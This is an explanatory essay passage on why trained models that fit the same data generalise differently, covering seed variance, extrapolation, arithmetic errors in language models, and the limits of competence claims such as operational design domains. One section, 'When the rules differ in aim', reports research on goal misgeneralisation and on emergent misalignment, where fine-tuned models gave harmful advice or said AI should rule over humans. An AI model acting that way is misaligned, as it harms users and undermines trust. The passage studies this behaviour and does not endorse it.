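*Pretraining* is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, on a large body of general text. It costs too much to repeat hundreds of times with a large model. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) therefore built a small artificial world and pretrained 278 models in it, changing only the seed. Each was a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, but with only six layers.

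The text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. It identified each city by a number and never gave coordinates, so a model had to infer a map from the statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned the models to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In every training example, either all four cities were in the Americas or none were. The test questions mixed the two groups. A rule that uses one map of the whole world fits the training examples, and so does a rule that uses two maps that don't line up.

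At the end of pretraining, the models' *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts its text, lay within a 5% band. After fine-tuning, their accuracy on mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. This 7.2-fold range is a little misleading, because guessing would score 6%. Yang and Park count a model as generalising only if it scores above 20.5%, slightly above the best score of any model pretrained on text that never linked the two groups. Of the 278 models, 216 failed to meet this standard, 47 scored between 20.5% and 30%, and only 15 scored higher.

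Ordinary measurements would not easily have identified those 15 models. Two of them were among the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss, and a random selection of 27 would include one or two. Accuracy on held-out familiar, unmixed questions correlated at 0.51 with accuracy on mixed ones, which accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. The median score on familiar questions was 89%, and many models that failed on mixed questions did just as well on familiar ones as the models that succeeded. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the models from earlier points in pretraining, chosen so that their losses were almost identical. Accuracy on mixed questions still ranged from 8% to 45%.

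The fine-tuning seed mattered less than the pretraining seed, which accounted for 74% of the variation in results when the researchers fine-tuned 43 of the models ten times each. They could not attribute a pretraining seed's good results to its starting weights or its data order alone. When they paired the starting weights from each of ten seeds with the data orders from the others, a seed's original score did not predict how well either part would do in a new pairing.

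They trace the difference to the internal map each model forms. In one experiment, they trained two failing models to match the internal activity of a successful one and continued the matching during fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed questions rose to 27% and 28%. Training the failing models to match the successful model's answers on pretraining text made the outputs more alike but left accuracy on mixed questions at about 7%. Two models can give similar answers on familiar text and still have internal differences that affect what they learn next.

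### Do seeds matter less in larger models?

The 278 models are tiny, and their world is artificial. Yang and Park also tested Pythia, a public family of language models trained on ordinary text with ten seeds at each size. They taught the models which city each of 400 invented people lived in and which country each city was in. They also trained the models to name the country for 240 of those people, then tested them on the other 160. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% among models with 160 million weights. Models with 410 million weights did better but varied more, from 30% to 54%.

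Results on ordinary text are more encouraging. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with five seeds at each size. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. If one model gives the *k*th possibility the probability *p*ₖ and another gives it *q*ₖ, the researchers measure the difference between the models by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

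Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*q*ₖ).

This is zero if the models agree exactly. It is about 0.37 if one model gives two candidate words probabilities of 90% and 10% and the other gives each 50%.

Models trained with different seeds start out making similar predictions, since they give every word about the same probability. Their predictions become more similar as the models learn which words are common. Between roughly step 256 and step 2,000, the predictions diverge as the models begin to use the surrounding text. After that, the larger models slowly become more alike again, while the smallest finish about as far apart as they began. Predictions improve throughout training, so the models can become more accurate and less alike at the same time. The models agree most on common words and on grammatical words such as "the". On rare words, they end up further apart than they were before training.

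Fehlauer and colleagues worked mostly with a small sample of ordinary English text, so their finding that larger models converge faster doesn't show that larger models will agree on new kinds of input. The Pythia results on invented people are a reason to doubt that they will. The largest language models in these experiments have 410 million weights, and today's leading ones are far larger. Yang and Park say they don't know whether their findings hold at greater scale.

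### Equal accuracy, different decisions

Two equally accurate models can decide the same person's case differently. Researchers call this *model multiplicity*, or predictive multiplicity. Suppose two models each approve or reject the same 1,000 loan applications and each gets 100 wrong, so both are 90% accurate. They never disagree if they are wrong about the same 100 applications, but they disagree about 200 if their errors don't overlap. More generally, two yes/no models with the same error rate *e*, where *e* is no more than half, can disagree on any share of cases from zero to 2*e*.

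Whenever two yes/no models disagree, one is right and the other is wrong. If they make the same number of errors overall, each is right in exactly half of their disagreements. Replacing one model with the other could therefore correct 100 decisions and make 100 others wrong. A bank that looked only at overall accuracy would see no change, but the new model could wrongly refuse people the old one would have accepted, even if the two models differed only in the random seed used to train them.

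Trained models often disagree, even on ordinary held-out cases. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16% of the held-out photographs on average, although their overall accuracy was almost identical. On ObjectNet they disagreed on 51%. The figures for BiT were 6% and 25%. Both answers can be wrong, because a photograph has many possible labels. Any two of the 100 BERT copies disagreed on about 7% of held-out sentence pairs, and on 28% of the pairs some copies were right and others wrong. Of Jordan's 60,000 image classifiers, 36% were right about one test image and 61% about another.

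D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model that predicts sudden kidney injury from hospital records, varying the seed and one part of the network's design. All 15 had similar scores on held-out records. The researchers then altered the times of day in the records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. This moved some risk scores across the threshold for predicting an injury. Two versions that differed only in the seed mostly changed their decisions at different points in the patients' records. The study used past records, so it didn't affect anyone's treatment, but in a working hospital such a change could delay or prevent a warning.

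Trained models can disagree even without distribution shift. The disagreement can affect someone whose case closely resembles the training examples and is well within the system's stated scope. Retraining and keeping the best-scoring copy won't help much, because the copies are almost equally good on familiar inputs. Often the case itself is unclear. Jordan notes that among images that 30% to 40% of trained networks label "cat", about 30% to 40% really are cats, which is one reason to treat disagreement as a warning.

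### What a sample of seeds can miss

Disagreement between trained copies proves that the procedure can return more than one rule, but agreement is only weaker evidence that it returns a single rule, because the copies are a sample of the models it could have returned. D'Amour and colleagues say that their method underestimates underspecification for this reason. They mostly changed the seed, whereas engineers also make many other choices for convenience, such as the step size at each stage of training. Those choices may lead to other rules with equally good held-out scores.

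Researchers who train only a few models can also miss rare outcomes. In the map experiment, 15 of 278 models scored 30% or more on mixed questions. A researcher who trained only ten, as D'Amour and colleagues did in their retina and skin experiments, would have had about a 57% chance of getting no model that scored this well, and might have concluded that models of this kind couldn't do the task. Even 278 runs would probably miss a rule that appears in one run in a thousand.

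Many consistent extensions, probably including quus, may never appear with any seed that is tried. Changing seeds therefore reveals only part of the disagreement region. That part is more useful than the rest to someone choosing a model, because it consists of differences that training is known to produce.

Copies that agree may also all be wrong, as the threshold rules were at a dose of 25. None of the 100 BERT copies scored above 4% on sentence pairs like "The student was stopped by the doctor" and "The student stopped the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second.

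## Which of the fitting rules does a trained model follow?

None of the 100 BERT copies could handle sentences like the one about the student and the doctor, so the random seed can't explain that failure. Since many rules fit the data, the copies' shared design and training procedure must have helped select a rule that ignored who stopped whom.

This inductive bias determines whether disagreement among the fitting rules does any harm. If it favours the intended rule, the system answers correctly however many other rules fit. For most networks, nobody can work out in advance which rule the bias favours, though one simple kind of network is an exception.

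### Straight lines beyond the data

Many networks consist of *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs. A ReLU with one input *x* calculates *wx* + *b*, where *w* and *b* are numbers that training adjusts, and outputs the result if it is positive or zero otherwise. Its graph is flat on one side of a bend and slopes on the other. A network combines many such units, so its graph is a chain of straight segments. Training can move the bends and tilt the segments but cannot curve them, and the two end segments continue forever.

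Suppose that such a network has to learn *x*² from examples evenly spaced between −3 and 3, at a distance *h* apart. One chain that fits simply joins each point to the next. Both this chain and *x*² itself are consistent extensions. The chain's last segment on the right has a slope of 6 − *h*. Beyond *x* = 3, the chain therefore falls short of *x*² by

*x*² − [9 + (6 − *h*)(*x* − 3)] = (*x* − 3)(*x* − 3 + *h*).

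Between neighbouring training points, its error is never more than *h*²/4.

| Training points | Spacing *h* | Largest error from −3 to 3 | Error at *x* = 6 | Error at *x* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0.25 | 12 | 56 |
| 61 | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 9.3 | 49.7 |
| 601 | 0.01 | 0.000025 | 9.03 | 49.07 |

Going from 7 points to 601 makes the largest error inside the interval ten thousand times smaller, but the error at *x* = 6 falls only from 12 to 9.03. More points from the same interval could never bring it below 9. A held-out test on that interval would show steady improvement without revealing the large error at *x* = 6.

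Real training does not join the points exactly. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted *x*² on this interval using small ReLU networks with at most twelve bends. As the number of training points rose from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, though the number of bends they used rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly improved the placement of the bends. To the right of 3, such a network predicts roughly 6*x* − 9, the line that the chain above approaches as *h* shrinks.

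Along any direction away from the origin, the predictions of a ReLU network with finitely many units eventually follow a straight line, but not necessarily soon. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that predictions straighten quickly for an infinitely wide network with two layers, trained on squared error in infinitesimally small steps. The slope along each direction approaches a constant, and the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/*t* at distance *t*. The researchers also trained finite networks of various depths and widths. Straight lines fitted their predictions outside the training range almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.99 (1 would be an exact fit).

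Xu and colleagues also proved that a network that continues in straight lines will extend a straight-line target correctly, provided that there are enough training data and they extend in every direction from the origin. Addition is such a target, since *x* + *y* rises at a constant rate in both numbers. But pairs of numbers from 0 to 56 cover only a quarter of the directions, because none of the numbers is negative. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a network trained on such pairs would follow plus. In the experiments, errors were much larger when the training data covered only some directions.

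The target can also have bends. The absolute value |*x*| is two straight lines that meet at zero, and Rocha and colleagues report that a ReLU network extrapolates it with almost no error if the training interval includes the bend. A ReLU network can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training on three of them does not reveal where the other forty-seven are.

Networks trained on the same data can extend it differently if they use different types of unit. Rocha and colleagues trained three networks of 64 units on *x*² between −3 and 3, and all three fitted that interval almost exactly. Outside it, the ReLU network continued in straight lines. The network of sigmoid units, whose output flattens at both ends, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The third network used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, and its predictions also ended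 up growing in nearly straight lines. At *x* = 200 it predicted about 1,100, but the correct value is 40,000. Xu and colleagues found that a two-layer network whose units square their inputs extended a quadratic target well, but a four-layer one did not, because squaring a square gives a fourth power.

Engineers can use this when they know something about the task. For example, the length of the shortest route to a town on a road map is the smallest value, over all the neighbouring towns, of the distance to the neighbour plus the length of the connecting road. If engineers build the "smallest value" step into the network, the network only has to learn addition, and straight lines suffice for that. Xu and colleagues tested designs of this kind on shortest paths and two other tasks, and the networks made good predictions on maps larger than any in training.

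Networks with many inputs often behave differently. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move further from the training data, predictions often approach a constant, close to the best single answer the network could give without seeing the input. If 70% of the photographs in a training set show cats, a cat recogniser that behaves this way would predict "cat" with a probability closer to 70% as images became less like the training photographs. The straight-line picture applies best to networks that have few inputs and can output a number of any size.

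### Does the network need the exact rule?

Rocha and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion, that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses is *structurally equivalent* to the process that generated the data, meaning that its parts and operations correspond to those of the process for every admissible input. A program that multiplies *x* by itself meets this condition, but a chain of line segments fitted to squares does not, however small its errors on the training interval. They say that this thesis is not a theorem and name results that would refute it, such as a fitted network that agreed exactly with a curved target on new inputs chosen by an adversary.

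The paper also discusses cases that are awkward for the thesis. A network of sigmoid units may stay close to a target that levels off, even far from the training data, without having learned the right rule. GraIL, which predicts missing facts in a graph of related entities, works on entities absent from its training set, even though a fitted function scores its answers. Rocha and colleagues reply that GraIL generalises by degrees but not exactly. The thesis therefore depends on what "generalises" means. If it means giving exactly the right answer everywhere, the thesis is close to true by definition, but if it means being right often enough to be useful, GraIL seems to be a counterexample.

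The distinction matters because many users can tolerate small errors. At *x* = 3.1, the line 6*x* − 9 gives 9.6, and the right answer is 9.61. Someone who needs *x*² to within 0.05 can use the line until *x* is about 3.22, although it is the wrong rule as soon as *x* passes 3.

### Adding longer numbers

A language model receives 68 and 57 as pieces of text, not as quantities, and writes its answer as text. We therefore can't tell from the straight-line results how it will extend addition.

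Barman and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning six language models on 50,000 sums each. The numbers in these sums had at most *n* digits, where *n* differed between models. They then tested each model on sums within that range and on slightly longer ones, and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three training runs.

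| Model | *n* | Up to *n* digits | *n* + 1 or *n* + 2 digits | *n* + 3 or *n* + 4 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OPT-125M | 6 | 36.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |

Three of the models did very well within their training range, but GPT-2 and OPT did not, so the failure of those two on longer sums is less surprising. Every model got abruptly worse just outside the range. Lucie-7B answered nearly all sums of up to 30 digits correctly but got 86% of those with 31 or 32 digits wrong.

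The training sums did not make this collapse inevitable. In another experiment, the researchers labelled each digit with its column so that Qwen3-0.6B could more easily match units with units and tens with tens. The labels contained no instructions for carrying. With training sums of the same lengths as before, accuracy rose from 0% to 73% on sums one or two digits longer than the training range, and from 0% to 34% on sums three or four digits longer. Adding information about each number's size and digits instead gave higher accuracy than column labels within the training range (98.5% against 91.8%), but lower accuracy on sums three or four digits longer (10% against 34%).

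A longer sum tests both whether a model can add and whether it can read a longer number, and the experiments by Barman and colleagues don't fully separate the two. A model might add each pair of digits correctly but be unable to tell which digits to pair once the numbers are longer than those in its training set. Barman and colleagues therefore don't conclude that the unmodified models had learned something like quus, with the boundary at *n* digits.

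### Supplying the rule

If a model fails only because it has picked the wrong rule, giving it the right one should help. Barman and colleagues wrote out a procedure for addition in the prompt. At each step, the model had to add the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, write down one digit of the answer, record the new carry, and remove the last digits. It had to list the result of every step before giving the sum. The researchers used 100 sums at each length.

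Qwen3-32B got 90% of the sums right at 5 digits but only 39% at 35 digits. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model, fell from 82% to zero. The researchers switched off Qwen's *thinking* mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning at length before answering, so its scores may understate what it can do.

Even the correct sums were poor evidence that Qwen3-32B had used the procedure. At 5 digits, only 24 of its 90 correct answers came with a correct list of steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote steps that lead to 100,000, then gave the right answer, 96,460. It removed the last digits correctly in more than 99.9% of steps, but its new carry was right only 49.4% of the time, about as often as if it had written the same carry at every step. According to an appendix to the paper, no executions were correct even under a more lenient check. That is hard to reconcile with the 24, but either figure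 shows that most of the correct sums came from some other method.

The procedure still seems to have helped on long sums. At 35 digits, Qwen3-32B scored 39% with the procedure, 26% when asked for the answer alone, and 14% when asked to plan briefly and work step by step. It is unclear why a mostly incorrect list of steps would improve the answer.

### Wrong rules and slips

A calculator that follows quus gives 5 for 68 + 57 every time. A tired clerk follows addition but occasionally slips. Strictly speaking, a deterministic program that makes slips also follows a rule other than addition, since it always gives the same wrong answers to the same inputs. But "addition with occasional slips" may describe its errors better than any other short rule.

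Slips and wrong rules tend to produce different patterns of error. If each step of a calculation succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of getting all *n* steps right is *pⁿ*. A 35-digit sum has seven times as many steps as a 5-digit sum, so a model that gets 90% of 5-digit sums right should get 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of 35-digit sums right. Qwen3-32B's 39% is not far below this, so accumulated slips could explain most of its decline, but they can't explain Lucie-7B's sudden fall after 30 digits.

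Larger commercial models also have trouble with long sums. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several of them, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add pairs of random numbers with 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. Without tools, every model became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, though not always steadily. Two kinds of error accounted for 63% of GPT-5's mistakes, 88% of Claude's and 92% of Gemini's.

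The first kind of error is a carrying mistake in a column whose digits add up to 9 or 10. A model might answer 79 to 26 + 43 by carrying a one that isn't there, or 60 to 26 + 44 by failing to carry. These errors look like slips. Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 such columns, which typically had about 75 digits, and recorded where the first carrying mistake occurred. For several models, the positions were close to what we would expect if every such column had the same independent risk of error. At a risk of 2% per column, a model would get all 15 right about 74% of the time.

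The second kind is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted by one or more places. These errors are less random. GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. It was noticeably more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which leaves no short group. Claude Opus 4.1, which appears to group digits in the same way, most often shifted a number by three places. The intended rule does not involve groups of three, so this part of the models' behaviour comes from their design.

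*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that all arithmetic errors are random. At three stages of training, accuracy was highest (96.8% to 100%) on sums in which a carry passed through every column, and lowest (65.6% to 73.8%) on sums whose digits looked likely to produce a long chain of carries but didn't. A system that added column by column and made occasional random errors should do no worse on the second group.

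### Longer tasks and tools

Slips matter more when a task has many steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, a model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The prompt contained everything the model needed to know, and the larger models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the chance that Qwen3-32B had made no error fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, this would have taken 69 turns.

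Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the more errors the model made next. The risk of error at each step therefore depended on earlier steps, whereas the formula *pⁿ* assumes independence. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not show this effect. They also completed far more steps in a single turn. At a success rate of 50%, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its error rate would be about one in 3,000 steps.

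In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026), of the company LeanMCP, used a harder calculation. They had the open model gpt-oss-120b use 196 tool calls to compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a piece of text into a 128-bit code. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them in the right order and copy four large numbers from one round to the next. If each call had a 99% chance of being correct, the final code would be correct only 14% of the time. Of the 34 runs that produced a code, 21 (62%) produced the correct one. Another 71 runs produced no code, in some cases because the researchers had stopped them during development. Counting every run would lower the success rate to 20%.

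Seven of the failures were long runs in which the model skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the 64. No successful run had this gap. Independent slips would be very unlikely to produce the same gap seven times.

The pattern of errors affects which remedies will work. If a system gets 5% of answers wrong through independent slips, taking the majority answer from three attempts cuts the error rate to about 0.7%. A system that follows quus would give 5 on all three attempts, so voting wouldn't help. In a second version of the MD5 experiment, Pai and Xian replaced the arithmetic tools with another copy of the model. They found that a majority vote over three attempts at the arithmetic corrected occasional slips, but it didn't fix errors in copying the four numbers between rounds.

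A tool can also replace the learned rule. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more accurate on long numbers when it could run code. It usually wrote a short program to do the addition, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from copying the result incorrectly. The low scores of small open models on long sums are therefore a poor guide to what a complete product can do. The commercial models tested date from 2025, so the results don't show how well their successors add.

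Slips can also cause failures where the fitting rules agree. Plus and quus both give 75 for 31 + 44, but a system that follows either of them unreliably may still answer 65.

### When the rules differ in aim

A system can also perform a task skilfully and pursue the wrong goal. The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which used CoinRun, a video game where a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The system learned by trial and error and received a reward for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, so aiming for the coin and aiming for the far right both earned the reward.

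When the researchers then moved the coin, the system still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels made the problem much less common, because going right no longer always earned the reward.

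Language models can acquire an unintended aim from a narrow set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with code that had security flaws and didn't mention them. At least two kinds of rule fit these examples: to write insecure code when asked for code, or to act against the user's interests in general. When asked about matters unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned models often answered normally, but sometimes they gave harmful advice or said that AI should rule over humans.

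The flawed code alone did not cause the broad misalignment. In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. Models fine-tuned on those examples did not become broadly misaligned, although the code was just as insecure. The difference seems to have come from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

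In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why training favours the general rule. They could train a model to give bad advice on one subject, such as medicine, and behave normally elsewhere, but only by adding a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Without the penalty, training tended to produce general misalignment. The general solution fitted the fine-tuning data more efficiently and was more stable when the researchers perturbed the model's weights.

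A preference for general rules helps a model learn addition from a few thousand sums. In these experiments, the same kind of preference led models trained on bad advice about one subject to behave badly across many subjects.

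## When does a system's claimed competence cover an unseen case?

A company could truthfully sell the fine-tuned Lucie-7B as a program that gets 98% of sums right when the numbers have no more than 30 digits. The program got 86% of slightly longer sums wrong, which would not contradict that claim but would contradict a claim that it adds numbers of any length.

Sellers often state only which cases a system handles, or only how well it does, and leave customers to guess the rest.

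### Universal, statistical and bounded claims

A hypothetical system adds two whole numbers correctly if both are below 100 and gives a wrong answer otherwise. Of the million ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, only 10,000 have both numbers below 100, so the system is wrong on the other 99%. But its users rarely enter a number of 100 or more, so it is wrong on only 2% of the sums they enter.

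| Claim | Form | Is it true of this system? |
|---|---|---|
| "Adds any two numbers below 1,000" | universal | No, it fails on 990,000 pairs |
| "Right on at least 97% of users' queries" | statistical | Yes, it is right on 98% |
| "Adds numbers below 100" | bounded | Yes, it is right on all 10,000 pairs |

One wrong answer, such as 5 for 568 + 57, refutes the universal claim. A bounded claim is a universal claim about a smaller set. It is worth naming separately because its author has drawn the boundary to leave out cases where the system fails or where nobody knows whether it works. A maker can also combine a boundary with a percentage, as in the Lucie-7B example.

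The 99% and the 2% describe the same errors with different weights. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives the general formula for aircraft systems:

probability of failure = Σ (probability of input *x*) × (1 if the answer to *x* is wrong, 0 if it is right),

where the sum runs over all inputs. If every pair below 1,000 is equally likely, the result is 0.99. With the users' own mix of sums it is 0.02.

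A tester could easily mistake a system that answers 98% of typical addition queries correctly for one that never makes an error. Someone who tries 50 typical queries has a 36% chance of seeing no error, because 0.98⁵⁰ is about 0.36. A tester who saw none might write "adds any two numbers below 1,000" on the label in good faith.

A statistical claim can also become false when the inputs change, even if the system does not. If the share of queries with large numbers rises from 2% to 4%, accuracy falls to 96%, and the 97% claim no longer holds. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and whose maker guarantees 90% accuracy in Germany. One tester correctly measures 94% on 900 cats and 100 dogs, and another correctly measures 86% on 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has roughly three dogs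 for every four cats, which gives 90.7%, so the guarantee holds there. It would fail anywhere that dogs made up more than half of the photographs.

A statistical claim covers some cases that the system gets wrong. The user who enters 568 + 57 has sent an ordinary query, so a claim about users' queries covers it. The answer is wrong, but the claim is still true because it allowed for errors on up to 3% of queries. That may not reassure users if the errors all fall on the same people. Among 1,000 users who send equal numbers of queries, the 2% of queries that fail could all come from 20 wholesalers whose every order includes a number above 100, in which case the system would fail on everything they send.

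A system's claimed competence also depends on whether errors are counted per image or per sign. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots about No Entry signs while their aircraft is taxiing. It checks 12 images in the time available and confirms a sign if enough of them contain a detection. The target for missed signs is 2 in 10,000 per flight, after an allowance for meeting two signs on an average flight. Suppose the system needs detections in at least six of the 12 images and misses the sign in 10% of images, independently. It would then fail to confirm a sign about once in 20,000 times, which would meet the target.

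The weak point in this calculation is its assumption of independence. Pai notes that once a network has stopped learning, it always gives the same answer to the same input. Twelve images of one sign in the same fog are similar, though not identical, so a network that misses the sign in the first may well miss it in the rest.

### Which inputs are reasonable?

People who describe a system's competence in ordinary language rely on listeners to exclude absurd cases. The seller of a chess program, for example, doesn't specify that the board must have one king of each colour. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (Davis, 2021) describes these exclusions formally. Any task has a set *X* of "reasonable" inputs, and the system accepts a set *I* of inputs that is usually much larger. Engineers gather a collection *C* of examples and divide it into a training set and a held-out test set.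 Ideally *C* would be a representative sample of *X*, but it often omits large parts of *X*, and the held-out test can't reveal these gaps because it also comes from *C*.

In chess, the difference between *X* and *I* is enormous but harmless. Each of the 64 squares can be empty or hold one of twelve kinds of piece, which allows 13⁶⁴ (about 2 × 10⁷¹) arrangements. Only about one in 1,300 has exactly one king of each colour. The rules do not define checkmate for a player with two kings, yet DeepMind's program AlphaZero would output a move for such a board. Davis sees no reason for DeepMind to spend time on such positions, because they cannot arise in a game.

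Davis's other main example is a network that Lample and Charton trained to do symbolic integration. An *elementary function* combines arithmetic, exponentials, trigonometric functions and their inverses. The training and test data contained only elementary functions whose integrals were also elementary, and the network did better on held-out functions than the commercial programs Mathematica and Matlab. But most complicated elementary functions, and some short ones such as sin(sin *x*), have no elementary integral. The network would still give an elementary answer for these, which would have to be wrong.

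A user could reasonably enter the inputs that are missing here. A student who wants to integrate sin(sin *x*) is asking an ordinary calculus question, and a program that "does integration" should reply that no elementary antiderivative exists. Davis considers the claim that the network outperforms Mathematica "more false than true".

Users sometimes cannot tell which inputs to a system are reasonable. VizWiz is a collection of photographs taken by blind people, each with a spoken question. Crowdworkers marked 28% of the questions as unanswerable, partly because many of the photographs were very poor. Most collections for training such systems contain only questions that the picture answers, so the system is trained on no examples in which it should decline. Davis's definition places unanswerable questions outside *X*. That seems too narrow for a product, since a blind customer often can't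 know whether the camera caught the label on a tin. If a company sells the product to blind people, its claim has to cover the photographs they take.

A claim in ordinary words therefore covers the inputs its audience could reasonably be expected to try, unless the maker has clearly excluded them. This rule leaves some cases borderline, but it excludes the board with two white kings and includes sin(sin *x*).

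### Disagreement and coverage together

Suppose the training set contains only numbers below 100, and the learner can choose only between addition and a rule that matches addition below 100 and gives 5 otherwise. Different labels then produce all four combinations of the two conditions for a practical failure, with each condition either met or unmet.

| | Fitting rules agree | Fitting rules disagree |
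|---|---|---|
| **Covered** | 31 + 44, on a machine that "adds numbers below 100" | 568 + 57, on a machine that "adds any two numbers below 1,000" |
| **Not covered** | 70 + 20, on a machine that "adds numbers up to 50" | 568 + 57, on a machine that "adds numbers below 100" |

When the rules disagree and the label covers the sum, the customer has been told to expect 625 but may get 5. These two conditions don't guarantee a failure, because the machine will still give 625 if training favoured the addition rule. Even if it gives 5, a customer who expected something over 600 will probably notice before the error does any harm. An answer of 615 would be more dangerous because it would be harder to notice.

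When all the rules that fit agree on a covered sum, the machine gets it right as long as one of those rules is the intended one and the machine applies its rule reliably. The clinic's threshold rules all recommended a dose of 25, which a claim to advise on any dose would have covered, but none of them was the intended rule.

If the rules disagree on a sum that the label excludes, a wrong answer doesn't make the label false. But someone who never saw the label, or forgot it, can still lose money because of that answer, and so can a customer of theirs who has never heard of the machine. That loss is a practical failure, so a practical failure can happen on a case the label doesn't cover. Coverage matters more for deciding whether the person was entitled to rely on the answer and who ought to put things right.

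The remaining combination is risky even though it looks harmless. The machine correctly gives 90 for 70 + 20, a sum its label doesn't cover. After a few months of such answers, the owner may reasonably conclude that the label is too cautious and try 568 + 57, which the machine may get wrong.

### Operating conditions for cars and aircraft

Engineers who build automated vehicles specify the conditions a system is designed for, known as its *operational design domain* (ODD). The standard reference, SAE International's J3016, defines these as the conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". They include weather, geography, time of day and type of road. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has a similar definition for any AI-based system, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and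 colleagues, 2026).

An ODD is a bounded claim about the conditions in which a system is designed to work. It states an intention and doesn't guarantee that the system will work everywhere within those conditions. Describing conditions instead of listing cases keeps an ODD short enough to write, but it also means that the ODD covers unseen cases that nobody has considered. For example, "dry motorway, in daylight" covers a motorway with a ladder lying across it, whether or not the engineers ever thought about ladders.

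The boundary is also difficult to draw. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center distinguish between the range of each condition and the relations among conditions. For example, a car's tightest turn depends on its speed, and an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather. If an ODD allows any speed up to 130 km/h and any rain up to a heavy shower, it also allows 130 km/h in a heavy shower, which the engineers may not have intended. Experts can usually state the ranges, but Christensen and colleagues argue that some of the relations are almost impossible to define in advance.

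They propose to calculate the boundary from recorded conditions instead. Each record has an *affinity* with any new set of conditions, close to 1 if the two are very similar and close to 0 if they are far apart. The method combines the affinities α₁, α₂ and so on into a single number,

α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…,

and counts the new conditions as inside the ODD if α reaches a threshold. With two records nearby, at affinities of 0.5 and 0.4, α is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. At a threshold of 0.6 the new conditions are inside, although neither record alone would have been enough. If the records include conditions known to lie outside the ODD, the method shrinks the influence of nearby records until those conditions are excluded.

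This would keep people from claiming competence in conditions far from any they had recorded. But a record shows only that the conditions occurred and that somebody accepted them as part of the ODD, not that the system gives right answers there. Rules that fit the training set may still give different answers inside the calculated boundary.

An ODD can also include how often each condition occurs. Pai treats these frequencies as a key requirement in aviation, since a failure rate means little without them. Wiesbrock likewise requires test cases for automated trains and cars to reflect both the range of conditions and their frequency.

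### Indications for medical devices

Medicine has a comparable practice. In the United States, a maker that wants approval for a new high-risk device has to state the device's *indications for use*, meaning the disease or condition it will diagnose or treat and the patients it is for. In 2018, the Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its indications specified adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease, and a single model of camera.

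Naming the camera was sensible. D'Amour and colleagues later found that their ten copies of a similar system differed more on an unfamiliar type of camera than on familiar ones. If a clinic uses a different camera, the case falls outside the claim, even though the patient and the disease are the same. The indications limit what the maker may claim, but American doctors may generally use an authorised device outside its indications if they judge it right for the patient.

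### "Intended purpose" in European law

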